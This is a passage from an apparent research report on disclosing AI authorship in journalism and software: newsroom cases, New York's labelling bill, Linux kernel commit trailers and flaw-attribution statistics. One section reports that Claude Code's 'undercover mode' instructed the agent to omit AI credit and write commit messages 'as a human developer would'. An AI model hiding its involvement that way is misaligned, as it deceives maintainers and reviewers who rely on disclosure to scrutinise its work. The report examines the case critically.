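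A general notice is less useful because it covers everything a desk publishes, so readers can't tell which stories or sentences came from AI. Cleveland.com, another Advance site, credits some stories to an "Express Desk", whose biography says that it uses AI tools and that staff review the results. In September 2026, the site put government reporter Kaitlin Durbin's name on a story that she had neither written nor reviewed, while she was on her honeymoon. The site later called this an error and changed the byline to the Express Desk, but until then anyone investigating the story would have started with the wrong person.

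A general policy can make an unlabelled article more misleading. One policy in the sample required journalists to disclose any AI assistance, so a reader who knew the policy would take a missing label as evidence that the journalist hadn't used AI. The two newspapers that banned AI, the New York Post and the student-run Michigan Daily, had each published an article that Pangram flagged.

### Why writers and publishers stay silent

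Readers think less of news when they know AI wrote it, much as they do with other work. Russell and colleagues cite experiments by Longoni and colleagues (2022) and by Toff and Simon (2025) in which people found news less credible when told that AI had written it. They also cite a survey in which 56% of Americans said they would have less confidence in an article if they knew AI had written it. Yet in another survey 76% considered it important to know whether a text came from AI, so many readers evidently want a label that would make them trust the newspaper less.

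In other research that Russell and colleagues cite, labelling a text as AI-written often did not make it less persuasive. A newspaper could therefore lose credibility by disclosing AI use without making its readers much more sceptical of the text.

Fast Company's *The impact of AI on local journalism* (2025) disputes that openness is so harmful. It argues that most scandals began because someone had passed off AI copy as human, and that open use, such as ESPN's AI summaries of some games, is "increasingly a non-event". This is plausible for match summaries and weather reports, where readers care mainly about the facts, but less convincing for advice columns. Russell and colleagues found AI-generated replies in the popular column *Dear Annie*, and a reader who asks Annie about a family quarrel presumably wants a person's answer. If newspapers label their weather reports but not their advice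 columns, the labels will make AI's role look more routine than it is.

The writer and the publisher have different reasons to stay silent. A freelancer who admits using AI may lose the commission, and an employee may lose the job. Under The Michigan Daily's policy, for example, editors can fire staff for using generative AI. Guest columnists have less to lose and may think it doesn't matter. After the investor Stanley Druckenmiller used AI to write a column for The Wall Street Journal in August 2026, he said its use was not relevant: "My name is on the piece. It's my message."

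Undisclosed AI text appeals to publishers because it is cheap and readers still take it for ordinary journalism. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, describes a business news site where one person publishes more than 50 stories a day. Brown Brothers Media, a network of websites, went much further by using invented journalists with false credentials. Its co-owner Justin Brown admitted this after the magazine Futurism investigated, and said that the company had stopped using those bylines in May 2026.

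When a freelancer hides AI use from an editor, the publisher doesn't know there is anything to disclose. At Brown Brothers, the publisher itself misled readers. In other cases, not disclosing AI use breaks no rule. Marie Claire Australia accidentally published a chatbot's comment on its own rewording in the middle of a film article, and the magazine's owner replied that the reporter had followed company policy. An audit of published articles would count all three cases as undisclosed AI use.

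### Reconstructing what happened

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer published a summer reading list that included books that do not exist. According to *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a record of such cases kept by the trade publication Press Gazette, the newspapers traced the list to a supplement from King Features, which sells ready-made content to newspapers. King Features had bought it from a freelancer, Marco Buscaglia, who confirmed that AI had produced part of it.

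The companies knew who had supplied the supplement to whom, so they could trace it to its author. But Buscaglia had not disclosed using AI, which King Features prohibited, and the Sun-Times had printed the supplement without having its editors review it or telling readers that another company had made it. The companies' published statements mention no chat logs or earlier drafts. The account of AI's role depends on Buscaglia's admission and does not show which other parts of the supplement came from AI.

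In September 2026, Science magazine removed an article about heartbeats and the brain by someone who had impersonated the British freelancer Caroline Williams. Tobitt (2026) reports in a later edition of *AI in journalism* that the magazine discovered the impersonation three months after publication, when its staff saw the real Williams's warnings online. The magazine had e-mails from the impostor and a first draft, which Williams later called "dry, clunky and badly written". Editors had improved the draft over several rounds, but neither they nor the article's interviewees had ever spoken to the author by phone or video.

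The editors then found that two of the quotations had already appeared in other writers' stories. That is evidence of copying, but a person can copy without AI. Nobody has produced the author's prompts or a chat log, so it seems likely but unproven that AI wrote the article. The draft might still help, because a detector could examine the original wording without the editors' changes.

The Danish newspaper Berlingske could explain its failure much more precisely. In May 2026 it removed seven paragraphs from an article and corrected two quotations. A journalist had used an AI tool to summarise expert quotations from an earlier Berlingske article, but the tool never received that article and made up the results. Editors can see from this that the journalist should have checked that the tool had the earlier article and compared the quotations with it. Berlingske suspended the journalist, whom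 it could presumably question as an employee, whereas Science had only an e-mail address.

A contract can help an outlet assign blame for fabricated text, but it doesn't help establish how the text was produced. The Journal of the Law Society of Scotland removed an article by a freelancer writing as Victoria Goldiee after people disputed the quotations attributed to them. Its editor concluded that the quotations were probably fabricated and that the freelancer had broken a contract. Nicholas Hune-Brown, a Toronto editor, had exposed Goldiee by contacting people quoted in several of the freelancer's stories, who denied having spoken to Goldiee. Checking with sources can show that a quotation is false, but not whether a chatbot or the writer invented it.

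Outlets also need to know what else a writer produced with AI. The New York Times stopped working with a book reviewer, Alex Preston, in March 2026 after a reader noticed that a review resembled one in The Guardian. Preston said that an AI tool had inserted the other reviewer's material, but that the earlier reviews had not involved AI. The Times found no problems in those earlier reviews. Without records from the time of writing, it could look for copied passages but could not confirm that AI had not been used.

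When a writer denies using AI, the matter may stay unresolved. In *We Got Hosed*, The Martello Journal (2026), a small literary magazine, apologised in December for publishing work that it was "very confident" AI had generated. The editors relied on an anonymous tip and their own analysis of the writing. The contributor denied it, and the editors decided not to name the person.

### Newsroom rules and union agreements

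Newspapers disagree about which uses of AI to prohibit. In August 2026 the Financial Times added a note to a column by Ricardo Hausmann, a Harvard economist, saying that using AI to condense a longer draft had broken its rules. Less than two weeks later, Paul Gigot, The Wall Street Journal's opinion editor, defended Druckenmiller's column. Gigot's test was whether the argument was the author's own and whether the author had the standing to make it. Hausmann's longer draft could have helped show whether the argument was his own, but it made no difference under the Financial Times's rule.

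Contributors may not know which rule applies. The Australian site Crikey removed four articles by Jo Tarnawsky, a former government chief of staff, who said she had used ChatGPT to proofread and suggest better phrasing. Crikey's editor admitted that nobody had sent her the guidelines beforehand. Russell and colleagues recommend that newspapers ask outside contributors for a statement about AI with each submission. A false statement would be better evidence of concealment than failing to mention AI is now.

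Journalists' unions have tried to make newsroom policies binding. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that news organisations can change their own guidelines at will and that nobody can enforce them (*New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists*, 2026). Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press opposes the FAIR News Act, which Schleuss supports, but agrees that contract negotiations have produced the strongest protections so far. But union contracts usually cover employees, whereas freelancers and guest columnists wrote the reading list and most of the flagged opinion pieces.

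### New York's labelling bill

In June 2026 New York's legislature passed the FAIR News Act, which has advanced further than any other state bill on AI in news. It would require a clear label on news content that generative AI had "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created". An outlet that left out the label could face a fine or a court order. Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to sign or veto it.

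The bill would exempt content that is eligible for copyright registration from its labeling requirement, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act Heads to Hochul for Signature* (2026). American copyright protects the human contribution to a work, so a publisher could argue that an editor's changes to an AI draft make the article eligible. Depending on how courts read the exemption, many "mixed" articles might not need a label.

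The legislature also dropped provisions that would have helped investigators inside newsrooms. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025) shows that the original version had separate sections on disclosure to news workers and oversight of AI systems. The final version keeps only the public label and its enforcement, so a newspaper could comply without recording which tool a reporter used or what the editor changed.

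Rottman objects that the government would be telling a news organisation what to print. Courts allow more regulation of advertising than of journalism, and Rottman argues that singling out AI from all the tools reporters use forces newspapers to take a side in a public controversy. Rottman also worries that officials could use court orders to stop publication. The free-speech group FIRE argues that newspapers might hesitate to criticise the state attorney general's office because it would help enforce the law.

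These objections are stronger against court orders than against the label itself, which would state a fact about how the article was made. But Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, points out that nobody knows where "substantial" use begins. An editor who fears a fine might label every article that involved any AI, and readers could then no longer tell whether AI had corrected a comma or written the story.

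The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a similar gap. It requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, but exempts text that a person has reviewed if someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Most newspapers could claim that exemption for an AI draft that an editor has read.

Hochul has given both supporters and opponents of the New York bill some reason for hope. She signed a law requiring labels on AI-generated performers in advertisements, but in November she vetoed a bill that would have made AI platforms warn users about inaccurate answers. She objected that it covered artistic and expressive content that nobody intends as fact (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). That objection applies less to news, but newspapers have at least as strong a claim to free-speech protection as chatbot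 companies.

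## How is AI authorship recorded, left out or removed in software?

Newspapers have no standard place to record AI's role in an article, but software projects do. Most of them keep their history in Git, a program that stores every commit and the exact lines it changed. A commit's message can end with trailers, which are structured lines that people and programs can search for. Here is an invented example:

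```
Author: Maria Ortiz <maria@example.org>
Date:   Tue May 12 2026

    Reject file names longer than 255 bytes

    A longer name overran the buffer and crashed the program.

    Assisted-by: ExampleAgent:2.1
    Signed-off-by: Maria Ortiz <maria@example.org>
```

The "Assisted-by" trailer records that version 2.1 of an AI tool helped with the change. "Signed-off-by" is older and has a legal purpose. Ortiz adds it to certify that she has the right to submit the code under the project's licence, a promise known as the Developer Certificate of Origin. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this line, because only humans can legally make the promise. The person who signs must also review any AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

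The signature shows who takes responsibility for the code, not who wrote it. If Ortiz deleted the "Assisted-by" line before submitting the commit, the code and her signature would look the same, and Git cannot check whether such lines are true or complete. Deleting the line later is harder to hide. Git computes each commit's identifier from its contents, including the message, so an edited commit gets a new identifier, and anyone who copied the project earlier still has the original.

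### Why some tools mark their work and others do not

Whether a commit records AI involvement depends largely on the tool. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can edit files and write the commit message themselves, so their makers can have them add a line disclosing the AI's involvement to every message. Some agents add a "Co-authored-by" line by default. An autocomplete tool such as the original GitHub Copilot suggests the next few lines in a code editor, and the person who accepts them later writes the commit message by hand. Git doesn't record how code was entered, so accepted suggestions and code pasted from a chatbot look the same as typed code.

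The marks are therefore a poor guide to how much AI contributed. An agent that corrected one misspelt comment may sign the commit, while a programmer who accepted 300 AI-suggested lines appears as the only author.

The defaults also affect how much an investigator can infer from a missing disclosure. A programmer who uses autocomplete has to type the disclosure and may have forgotten. If an agent adds one by default, somebody has to delete it or turn it off in the settings. This is deliberate but not always meant to deceive, because some projects require contributors to do it.

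### What 281 policies require

In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) searched the 2,000 most popular active projects on the software-hosting website GitHub for rules on AI contributions. They found rules in 245 projects, about one in eight, and added 36 policies from other well-known projects and organisations. Of the 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI-written code and 14.9% forbid it. Almost half (48.8%) require contributors to disclose AI use, 4.6% explicitly make disclosure optional, and 46.6% do not mention it.

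In most popular projects, a contributor who says nothing about AI breaks no written rule that the researchers could find. The rules that do exist are very new. Of 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, created 84 in 2026 and had already revised about half. An investigator checking whether somebody broke a rule would have to look up the version in force on the day of the commit.

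The policies also differ on where a disclosure belongs. Of the 105 places they name, 68 are pull request descriptions and 28 are commit messages. A pull request is a contributor's request that the project accept one or more commits. Its description is stored on GitHub, while commit messages are part of the Git history, so an organisation that copies the history to its own servers gets the trailers in those messages but not the pull request descriptions.

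Contributors usually have to describe how they used AI or name the tool. Only nine policies ask for the model version, which an investigator would need to find everything one faulty model wrote. Many policies require disclosure only of "significant" or "substantial" use. The Godot game engine project presumes that a change of fewer than 15 lines is trivial, although a single wrong line can create a serious security flaw.

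Some projects restrict which trailers contributors may use to credit AI. RustPython, a version of the Python programming language, requires an "Assisted-by" trailer naming the tool and model but forbids "Co-authored-by". Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, requires contributors to disclose AI help but bans all trailers that credit AI, according to a report that Laurent Pinchart (2026) quoted on a Linux mailing list.

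The maintainers of Requests, a widely used Python library for fetching data from websites, accept AI-assisted code but tell contributors that they "must remove any LLM co-author tags" and take full ownership of every line. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding agents.) A contributor who follows this rule is not deceiving the maintainers, who wrote it. But anyone who later searches the project's history for AI co-author tags will miss that contribution and may count it as human work.

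The likely reason for such rules is that a co-author normally shares responsibility for the work. The policy of systemd, a basic component of most Linux systems, treats AI like older text-processing tools and forbids any credit that would suggest the AI owns part of a contribution. Carlos Maiolino (2026) quoted this policy with approval. Journals banned AI authors for much the same reason, but they asked for a declaration of AI use instead. Of the policies that Hora and colleagues quote, the one from Requests comes closest to removing the credit without replacing it.

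Other policies give contributors a reason not to disclose AI use. Fifteen of the 281 forbid AI for any contribution, so contributors who admit using it can expect rejection. Hora and colleagues also counted 39 threats to ban or block people who submit poor AI-generated work. The Ghostty project, which develops a terminal program, puts such people on a public list that other projects can use. These sanctions target poor work rather than AI use itself, but a newcomer may not trust a maintainer to tell the difference. The Deno project, which develops a tool for running JavaScript, tries to avoid this problem by promising not to penalize AI use and rejecting pull requests only when it suspects that the contributor has hidden it.

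A few projects ask contributors how much AI was involved. Kornia, a computer-vision library, has them choose between "human-written", "AI-assisted" and "AI-generated". Its policy says that the line between the last two is fuzzy and that contributors won't be punished for choosing wrongly.

### The Linux kernel and the "Assisted-by" tag

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system on most web servers and all Android phones. Its developers send proposed changes, called patches, to public mailing lists and argue about their rules there too, so the dispute over AI trailers is unusually well documented.

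In July 2025, before the Linux kernel had a rule on disclosing AI use, David Alan Gilbert (2025) proposed a "Generated-by" trailer giving the tool's name and version, and wanted contributors to include the prompt where possible. Steven Rostedt, a maintainer, supported the idea. He had learned from a news article that AI had written a patch sent to him, and thought he would have caught a very minor mistake in it if he had known to look more closely. He suggested crediting a tool whenever a person would get credit for the same amount of help.

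Sasha Levin, another maintainer, doubted that anyone could say where a tool's help becomes authorship. Ordinary code checkers already propose fixes and can apply them automatically. Autocomplete can finish a variable's name or write a whole function from a one-line comment, with no obvious cutoff between the two.

At a summit in late 2025, the maintainers nevertheless agreed that contributors should disclose their tools. Levin wrote the rule without promising to enforce it, and it came out with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). It asked for a trailer in this form:

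```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus
```

In January 2026, while maintainers were still discussing a related document, Linux creator Linus Torvalds (2026) insisted that the kernel's documentation treat AI as "just a tool" and not take sides on whether it would ruin software or revolutionise it. He wrote that the documentation "is for good actors", and he thought it pointless to write rules against AI slop, meaning careless AI output that people submit in bulk, because the people who send it will not label it.

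If Torvalds is right, careless contributors are more likely to leave out the trailers. Suppose careful contributors label 100 AI-assisted commits, two of which have serious flaws, and careless contributors submit another 100 without labels, ten of which have serious flaws. The labelled commits have a flaw rate of 2%, but the rate for all AI-assisted commits is 6%. The ten flawed commits without labels are also wrongly attributed to human programmers.

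### "Free advertising"

On 1 July 2026 Christian Brauner (2026), a kernel maintainer, proposed replacing the tool and model names in the commit trailer with "LLM". He complained that the Git history had become "a free advertising platform" for AI companies. He would have preferred to drop the rule, since most people outside the core group ignored it, but the shorter trailer would still alert reviewers who wanted to be more careful with AI-generated code.

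Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, replied within minutes with two reasons for naming the model. Developers could find the commits a model had affected if a court ruled that its output infringed copyright, or if it turned out to be prone to a particular kind of security flaw. Corbet said he could not guess whether either use would prove valuable.

He also counted the trailers and found them on 706 commits in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. Corbet asked the others what share of patches they thought was really AI-assisted, and argued that maintainers should either enforce the rule or drop it.

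The next day Jeff Layton proposed dropping it, arguing that the data was flawed and that nobody had explained what it was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, objected. In an exchange that Lorenzo Stoakes (2026) quoted, Kroah-Hartman wrote that he wanted to know when a patch involved an LLM so that he could review it accordingly, and that he didn't care if contributors made up a name. He could ask anyone he suspected of leaving out the trailer, and if they lied, "that's on them".

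Corbet offered some evidence that most omissions were innocent. When he asked documentation contributors about the source of their work, they tended to admit using AI, apologise and add the trailer from then on. He considered ignorance of the rule one of the main reasons people broke it. His experience covers only contributors whose work had prompted the question, and someone a maintainer has just caught has good reason to plead ignorance. But contributors determined to hide their AI use could have denied it, and by Corbet's account those he asked tended not to.

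Other developers objected to model names on more practical grounds. Theodore Ts'o, quoted by Mauro Carvalho Chehab (2026), pointed out that some contributors might be using unreleased products with secret names. Pinchart wanted contributors to disclose AI use in the e-mail that accompanies a patch but keep it out of the permanent history. That would help reviewers, who read the e-mail, more than it would help anyone reading the code years later.

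### The trailer after July 2026

By 22 July the two sides had converged on "Assisted-by: LLM", and Layton (2026) endorsed it. Corbet (2026) posted the change that day but was nervous about applying it without a clear consensus. He also said that at least one maintainer had been removing the "Assisted-by" trailers from patches before adding them to the kernel, and asked whether the shorter version would be enough to stop this. The first people to reply approved the change or suggested refinements, but did not answer his question. Hora and colleagues report that the kernel project has since removed the requirement to name the model.

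When a maintainer strips a trailer, the Git history loses evidence that the contributor had provided, and the contributor appears to have ignored the rule. The maintainer may have objected to the advertising rather than wanted to hide AI's role, but the effect is the same. An investigator could still recover the trailer from the original e-mails, which remain in public archives. Comparing those e-mails with the final commits would show how many trailers maintainers had removed, and so how far Corbet's 5% understates what contributors disclosed.

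Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested another format in reply to Corbet's patch. He had taught an AI agent to list the tasks it had helped with, such as design, writing code or testing. The table compares what an investigator could learn from each proposal.

| Record | What an investigator could learn from it |
|---|---|
| "Generated-by" with tool, version and prompt | Which model helped and what the contributor asked it to do |
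| "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus" | Which model helped, but not with what |
| "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]" | What AI helped with, but not which model |
| "Assisted-by: LLM" | Only that AI helped |
| A note in the e-mail | Whatever the contributor wrote, if the investigator finds the e-mail |
| No trailer, or one that a maintainer removed | Nothing from the Git history |

Suppose one model turns out to leave out an important safety check, and it helped with 50 of the 706 labelled commits. Under the original rule, a single search would list those 50. With "Assisted-by: LLM", someone would have to examine all 706, or about 14,000 commits if there were no trailers. A search for labelled commits would always miss patches whose authors used the same model without mentioning it.

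A reviewer loses little with the shorter trailer, because they need to know only that AI was involved. Researchers can still compare flaw rates in labelled and unlabelled code, with the problems that the next section describes. The lost detail matters most in Corbet's two cases, in which a particular model turns out to be faulty or legally tainted. If the change persuades more people to use the trailer, the kernel's developers may still benefit overall, since a vague record of most AI-assisted commits could be more useful than a precise record of a few.

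### How often developers credit AI

Kraishan (2025), in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, examined 14,300 commits made between 2023 and 2025 in 7,393 GitHub projects. Based on the wording of the commit messages, a program classified 29.5% of the commits as explicitly crediting AI, with phrases such as "generated by Claude", and another 64.8% as mentioning an AI tool without crediting it. Explicit credit appeared in 80.5% of commits that mentioned Claude, compared with 12.2% for ChatGPT, 9.0% for Copilot and 8.6% for Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI.

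These figures can't show how many developers don't disclose their AI use, because Kraishan found the commits by searching for the names of AI tools and phrases such as "AI-generated". A commit by someone who used AI and never mentioned it would not normally appear in the sample. For the same reason, the study's statement that 95.2% of the commits used AI reflects the search method and can't be generalized to all software.

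Some of the commits without explicit credit have messages such as "Adding Copilot support", which describe a feature of the software and are not evidence that Copilot wrote any of it. The 9.0% therefore does not mean that nine in ten Copilot users withhold credit.

Kraishan attributes the difference between Claude and Copilot to the culture around each tool. Anthropic emphasises transparency, while Copilot is so integrated into the editor that its suggestions may feel like part of ordinary typing. Automatic trailers are a simpler explanation for much of the difference. They would also help explain why explicit credit jumped from 6.0% of AI-related commits in July 2025 to 58.9% in September. Many developers can start using an agent that signs its commits within two months, but their attitudes rarely change that much in that time.

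The study also found that other developers left an average of 3.68 comments on pull requests with explicit credit, against 3.05 on those that only mentioned an AI tool. Questions made up 38% of the comments on the first group and 31% on the second. The tone was almost the same, at −0.040 and −0.021 on a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive).

This looks milder than the result of the experiment described earlier, in which engineers rated the author of identical code 9% less competent if they believed AI had helped. But Kraishan compared developers who credited AI to developers who mentioned it in some other way, not to those who stayed silent, so the study does not show what a developer would gain by not mentioning AI. Its measure of tone is also crude, because it counts words such as "bug" and "wrong" as negative, though programmers routinely use them without hostility. And a reviewer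 who thinks less of the author may not write that down.

### Disclosure in scientific software

Choosing the projects before counting disclosures gives a better estimate of how often people disclose AI use. Li, Chase and colleagues (2026) did this in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, with 11 projects for quantum computing and eight other scientific projects in Python. They searched pull requests from January to September 2026, after removing the standard text in which projects ask about AI so that it would not count as a disclosure. Disclosures appeared in 0.43% of pull requests in the median quantum project and 4.56% in the median project of the other group.

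The rates for commits were 0.57% and 1.54%, but these cover only attribution lines such as trailers, not anything a developer wrote in ordinary prose.

All eight general scientific projects ask about AI in the form contributors fill in with a pull request, whereas only three of the 11 quantum projects do. That could account for much of the tenfold difference, just as engineering authors disclosed more when Elsevier gave them a separate place to do it. But the rates varied more within each group than between the groups, and with so few projects it is hard to separate the form's effect from their other differences.

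Li and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound on AI use. In a survey of people who use or develop quantum software, 715 of the 917 who answered a question about AI said they used it for quantum work. The survey result isn't directly comparable with the pull request figures, since many respondents may never have contributed to the 11 projects and could have used AI only to read papers. Still, it would be surprising if AI had helped with fewer than one pull request in 200 when more than three-quarters of the respondents used it.

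One person who consistently discloses AI use can also distort the totals. In one of the projects, a single maintainer made 1,107 of the 1,145 commits with a disclosure in the project's history. Half of the project's commits from 2026 disclosed AI use, but that rate doesn't show that its contributors were generally open about it. A researcher who used the project to compare AI-assisted with human code would mostly be comparing that maintainer's code with everyone else's.

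Estimates of how many projects use coding agents depend on the same marks. Hora and colleagues cite research that put adoption at close to 30% across GitHub in early 2026 and at 76% in new projects, and they note that researchers can find agents' contributions only through the traces that disclosure leaves. If many projects followed Requests in ordering contributors to remove co-author tags, measured adoption could fall even if developers used AI as much as before.

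### Claude Code's undercover mode

Claude Code has included an "undercover mode" for Anthropic employees who contribute to public projects. Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026) describes the mode's instructions to leave AI credit and Anthropic's internal code names out of commit messages and pull requests. The mode became public after the security researcher Chaofan Shou announced on 31 March 2026 that an update had accidentally exposed the program's full source code, about 512,000 lines. Kilo makes a rival coding agent and used the leak to argue that such tools should be open source, but its account gives both sides of the debate.

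Critics pointed to an instruction to write commit messages "as a human developer would". They thought Anthropic was having its AI pose as a person in projects whose maintainers might have wanted to know that AI was involved. Other programmers who read the file thought it was mostly about secrecy, because a commit message that named an unreleased model would have revealed Anthropic's plans. *Inside Claude Code* (2026) similarly suggests that the feature let Anthropic test new models and work with unannounced partners without revealing them.

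Anthropic confirmed the leak and called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". The company did not address undercover mode in that statement, so its reasons for the mode can only be inferred.

The need to keep code names secret is real, and Ts'o raised the same problem when he argued against requiring model names in the kernel. But it explains only part of what the feature did, because Anthropic could have removed the names and kept a general statement that AI had helped. The instructions removed both. Anthropic also had little reason to hide that its staff used AI, since Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, had openly said that Claude Code wrote all of his recent contributions to it. However, a maintainer who received a commit made under these instructions could not have learned from Cherny's remarks that AI had written it.

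Employees could still have disclosed their AI use by hand. Not doing so would have broken no rule in a project without a disclosure policy, but in a project such as the kernel, an employee who relied on the automatic message would have left out a trailer that the rules called for. "Assisted-by: LLM" would have met the kernel's present rule without revealing which model Anthropic was testing.

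## What do incident investigators lose when AI involvement is missing?

An AI-assisted commit that isn't marked as one can mislead anyone who later investigates a security flaw or an outage. The steps in Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar show where a missing mark harms an investigation.

### How the Radar traces a flaw

One flaw on the Radar's list was in the AI assistant OpenClaw. Zhao believes AI wrote most of OpenClaw's code. OpenClaw's owner can list the people who may contact it through Feishu, a workplace chat app. Until February 2026, OpenClaw checked senders' display names as well as their fixed IDs against this list. Anyone can change their display name, so an attacker could get past the check by changing theirs to an approved ID.

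According to its own account of its method, Vibe Security Radar starts by collecting security advisories, the public notices that describe such flaws, from several databases. It checks each advisory for a link to the commit that fixed the flaw. If there is no link, it searches GitHub for commits that mention the flaw's identification number.

The Radar then traces the flaw back by running Git's "blame" function on the lines that the fix replaced, which shows the commit that last changed each one. This can identify the wrong commit, for instance if someone only reformatted a line after the original mistake. Missing checks are harder to trace than faulty ones, because the fix may only add lines and replace none. That could matter a great deal for AI-written code, since Zhao says agents sometimes build features with no authentication, the step that makes users prove who they are.

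Next, the Radar searches the commit for the marks of 40 AI tools, such as co-author trailers, bot email addresses and typical phrases in the message. It ignores older bots that only do routine jobs. Many projects "squash" several commits into one before adding them to the main history, which can remove the marks. The Radar therefore also requests the original commits from GitHub.

Finally, AI models judge whether the marked commit caused the flaw or merely touched the same file. A quick screening first removes the clearly unrelated cases. About one in five of the cases that pass is a false alarm, according to the software's documentation, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*. An AI agent with access to the project's full history then examines the remaining cases more closely.

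The models check only commits that carry a mark of AI involvement, so they can remove a flaw from the Radar's results if it was wrongly linked to AI, but they can't add one that came from an unmarked commit.

### 74 confirmed cases and several hundred suspected ones

Georgia Tech reports that 14 of the 74 cases the team had confirmed by 20 March 2026 were critical and 25 were high severity. Eighteen dated from 2025. The monthly count then rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March.

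More people were using coding agents that sign their work, and more flaws of every kind were being reported, so the increase does not mean that AI-written code became six times as dangerous in two months. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) found that GitHub reviewed at most 422 advisories in any month of 2025, but at least 1,366 in March 2026.

By 24 March, Georgia Tech SSLab's dashboard showed a total of 78 cases from 46,831 advisories. The Radar can't trace a flaw without a fix, and it had found one for only 24% of the advisories, or about 11,200. The 78 cases are 0.17% of all the advisories and 0.7% of those with a fix. The first percentage is an especially poor guide to AI's share of the flaws, because for most of the advisories the Radar never got as far as looking for an AI mark.

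Segal and colleagues have more recent figures, but these measure something else. They examined the commits cited by advisories up to September 2026 and found marks of AI use in the commits of 469 advisories. An advisory usually cites the commit that fixed the flaw, so most of these marks probably show AI helping with a repair. Anyone who treated the 469 as an update of the Radar's 78 would blame AI for flaws it had helped to fix.

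Zhao's team thinks the true number of flaws from AI-written code is five to ten times what the Radar detects. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Zhao put it at roughly 400 to 700, citing OpenClaw. Both figures are informed guesses. The team confirmed that AI wrote the code behind 20 of OpenClaw's 300 or so advisories. If AI wrote the code behind nearly all of them, that project alone would add some 280 cases to the 74 detected, for a total of about 350. Reaching 400 would then take very few hidden cases in other projects, but reaching 700 would take several hundred.

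Zhao also told The Register that Claude Code alone appears in more than 4% of public commits on GitHub. If AI had caused only 74 of some 50,000 flaws, its code would have to be far safer than human code, which Zhao does not find credible. The comparison is good evidence that the count is incomplete, but it overstates how many cases are missing, because many of the flaws published in 2025 and 2026 were probably in code that people wrote before coding agents existed.

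According to Zhao, OpenClaw's developers removed most of the AI traces. Some may have done so deliberately, but squashing commits can also remove a trailer accidentally. The problem has probably grown, since OpenClaw had 629 reviewed advisories by September 2026.

### Why the tool that signs its work looks worst

Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 35 cases in March 2026, GitHub Copilot for four, Devin for two, and Aether and Cursor for one each. Zhao attributed Claude Code's lead mostly to its automatic signature, which Copilot's inline suggestions lack. Claude Code is also very popular, which would raise its count even if every tool left a signature.

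Some AI coding agents leave far more traces in commits than others. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched a collection of more than 180 million software repositories. In the data up to autumn 2025, they found 850,157 commits with signs of Claude Code and only 843 with signs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But in a separate collection of pull requests, Codex was the most common agent and Claude Code was almost absent. Anyone who traces flaws to AI tools by looking for marks in commits will attribute many to Claude Code and hardly any to Codex, regardless of which writes safer code.

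Suppose two tools each write 10,000 changes, and 1% of each tool's changes contain a security flaw. Tool A signs 90% of its changes and tool B signs 10%. Investigators will link 90 flaws to A and 10 to B, so A looks nine times as dangerous. They could correct this by dividing each count by the tool's number of signed changes, which gives 1% for both (90 of 9,000 for A and 10 of 1,000 for B).

A public ranking by number of flaws would therefore reward toolmakers for dropping the signature. Tool A's maker could move from last place to first without fixing any flaws. There is no evidence that any company has removed its signature for this reason, but buyers and journalists who quote the raw counts give companies a motive to do so. Segal and colleagues warn against using raw counts to rank tools in their own data, where 306 of the 448 advisories that directly credit AI name Claude.

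Marks can also wrongly indicate AI involvement. Segal and colleagues discarded 29 of the 498 advisories their software first flagged because the co-author named Devin was a person, not the coding agent of that name. One prolific contributor accounted for 28 of them.

### When missing marks reverse the result

Dividing by the number of signed changes gives an accurate rate only if those changes are typical of the tool's work. If they are unusually good or bad, the missing signatures bias the rate, just as hidden AI use distorted the comparison of job applicants.

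Suppose AI wrote 4,000 of the 10,000 changes to a large software project, and 120 of those AI-written changes (3%) have a serious flaw. People wrote the other 6,000, and 60 of those (1%) have a serious flaw. A researcher who knew the origin of every change would find that AI-written changes were three times as likely to be seriously flawed.

Now suppose that only a random quarter of the AI changes carry a mark. The marked group has 1,000 changes and 30 flaws, so its flaw rate is still 3%. But the unmarked group contains the other 3,000 AI changes along with all the human ones, and its rate is

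$$\frac{90+60}{3{,}000+6{,}000}=\frac{150}{9{,}000}\approx 1.67\%.$$

The apparent ratio falls from 3 to 1.8, because the researcher is now comparing AI code with a mixture of human and AI code.

The result can reverse if the people who keep the marks are the careful ones. If 1.5% of the marked changes are flawed, or 15 out of 1,000, the remaining 105 flawed AI changes are in the unmarked group, and that group's rate rises to 165 in 9,000, or 1.83%. AI-written code then looks safer than human code, although it is three times as likely to be flawed.

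The records can also make AI look worse than it is. Agents that sign commits by default will mark the work of people who never read the commit message and may not read the code either. If 6% of the marked changes are flawed, AI-assisted changes will appear to be flawed four and a half times as often as the rest.

| AI changes that carry a mark | Flaw rate, marked | Flaw rate, unmarked | Apparent ratio |
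|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 | 3% | 1% | 3.0 |
| A random 1,000 | 3% | 1.67% | 1.8 |
| The 1,000 most careful | 1.5% | 1.83% | 0.8 |
| 1,000 careless ones | 6% | 1.33% | 4.5 |

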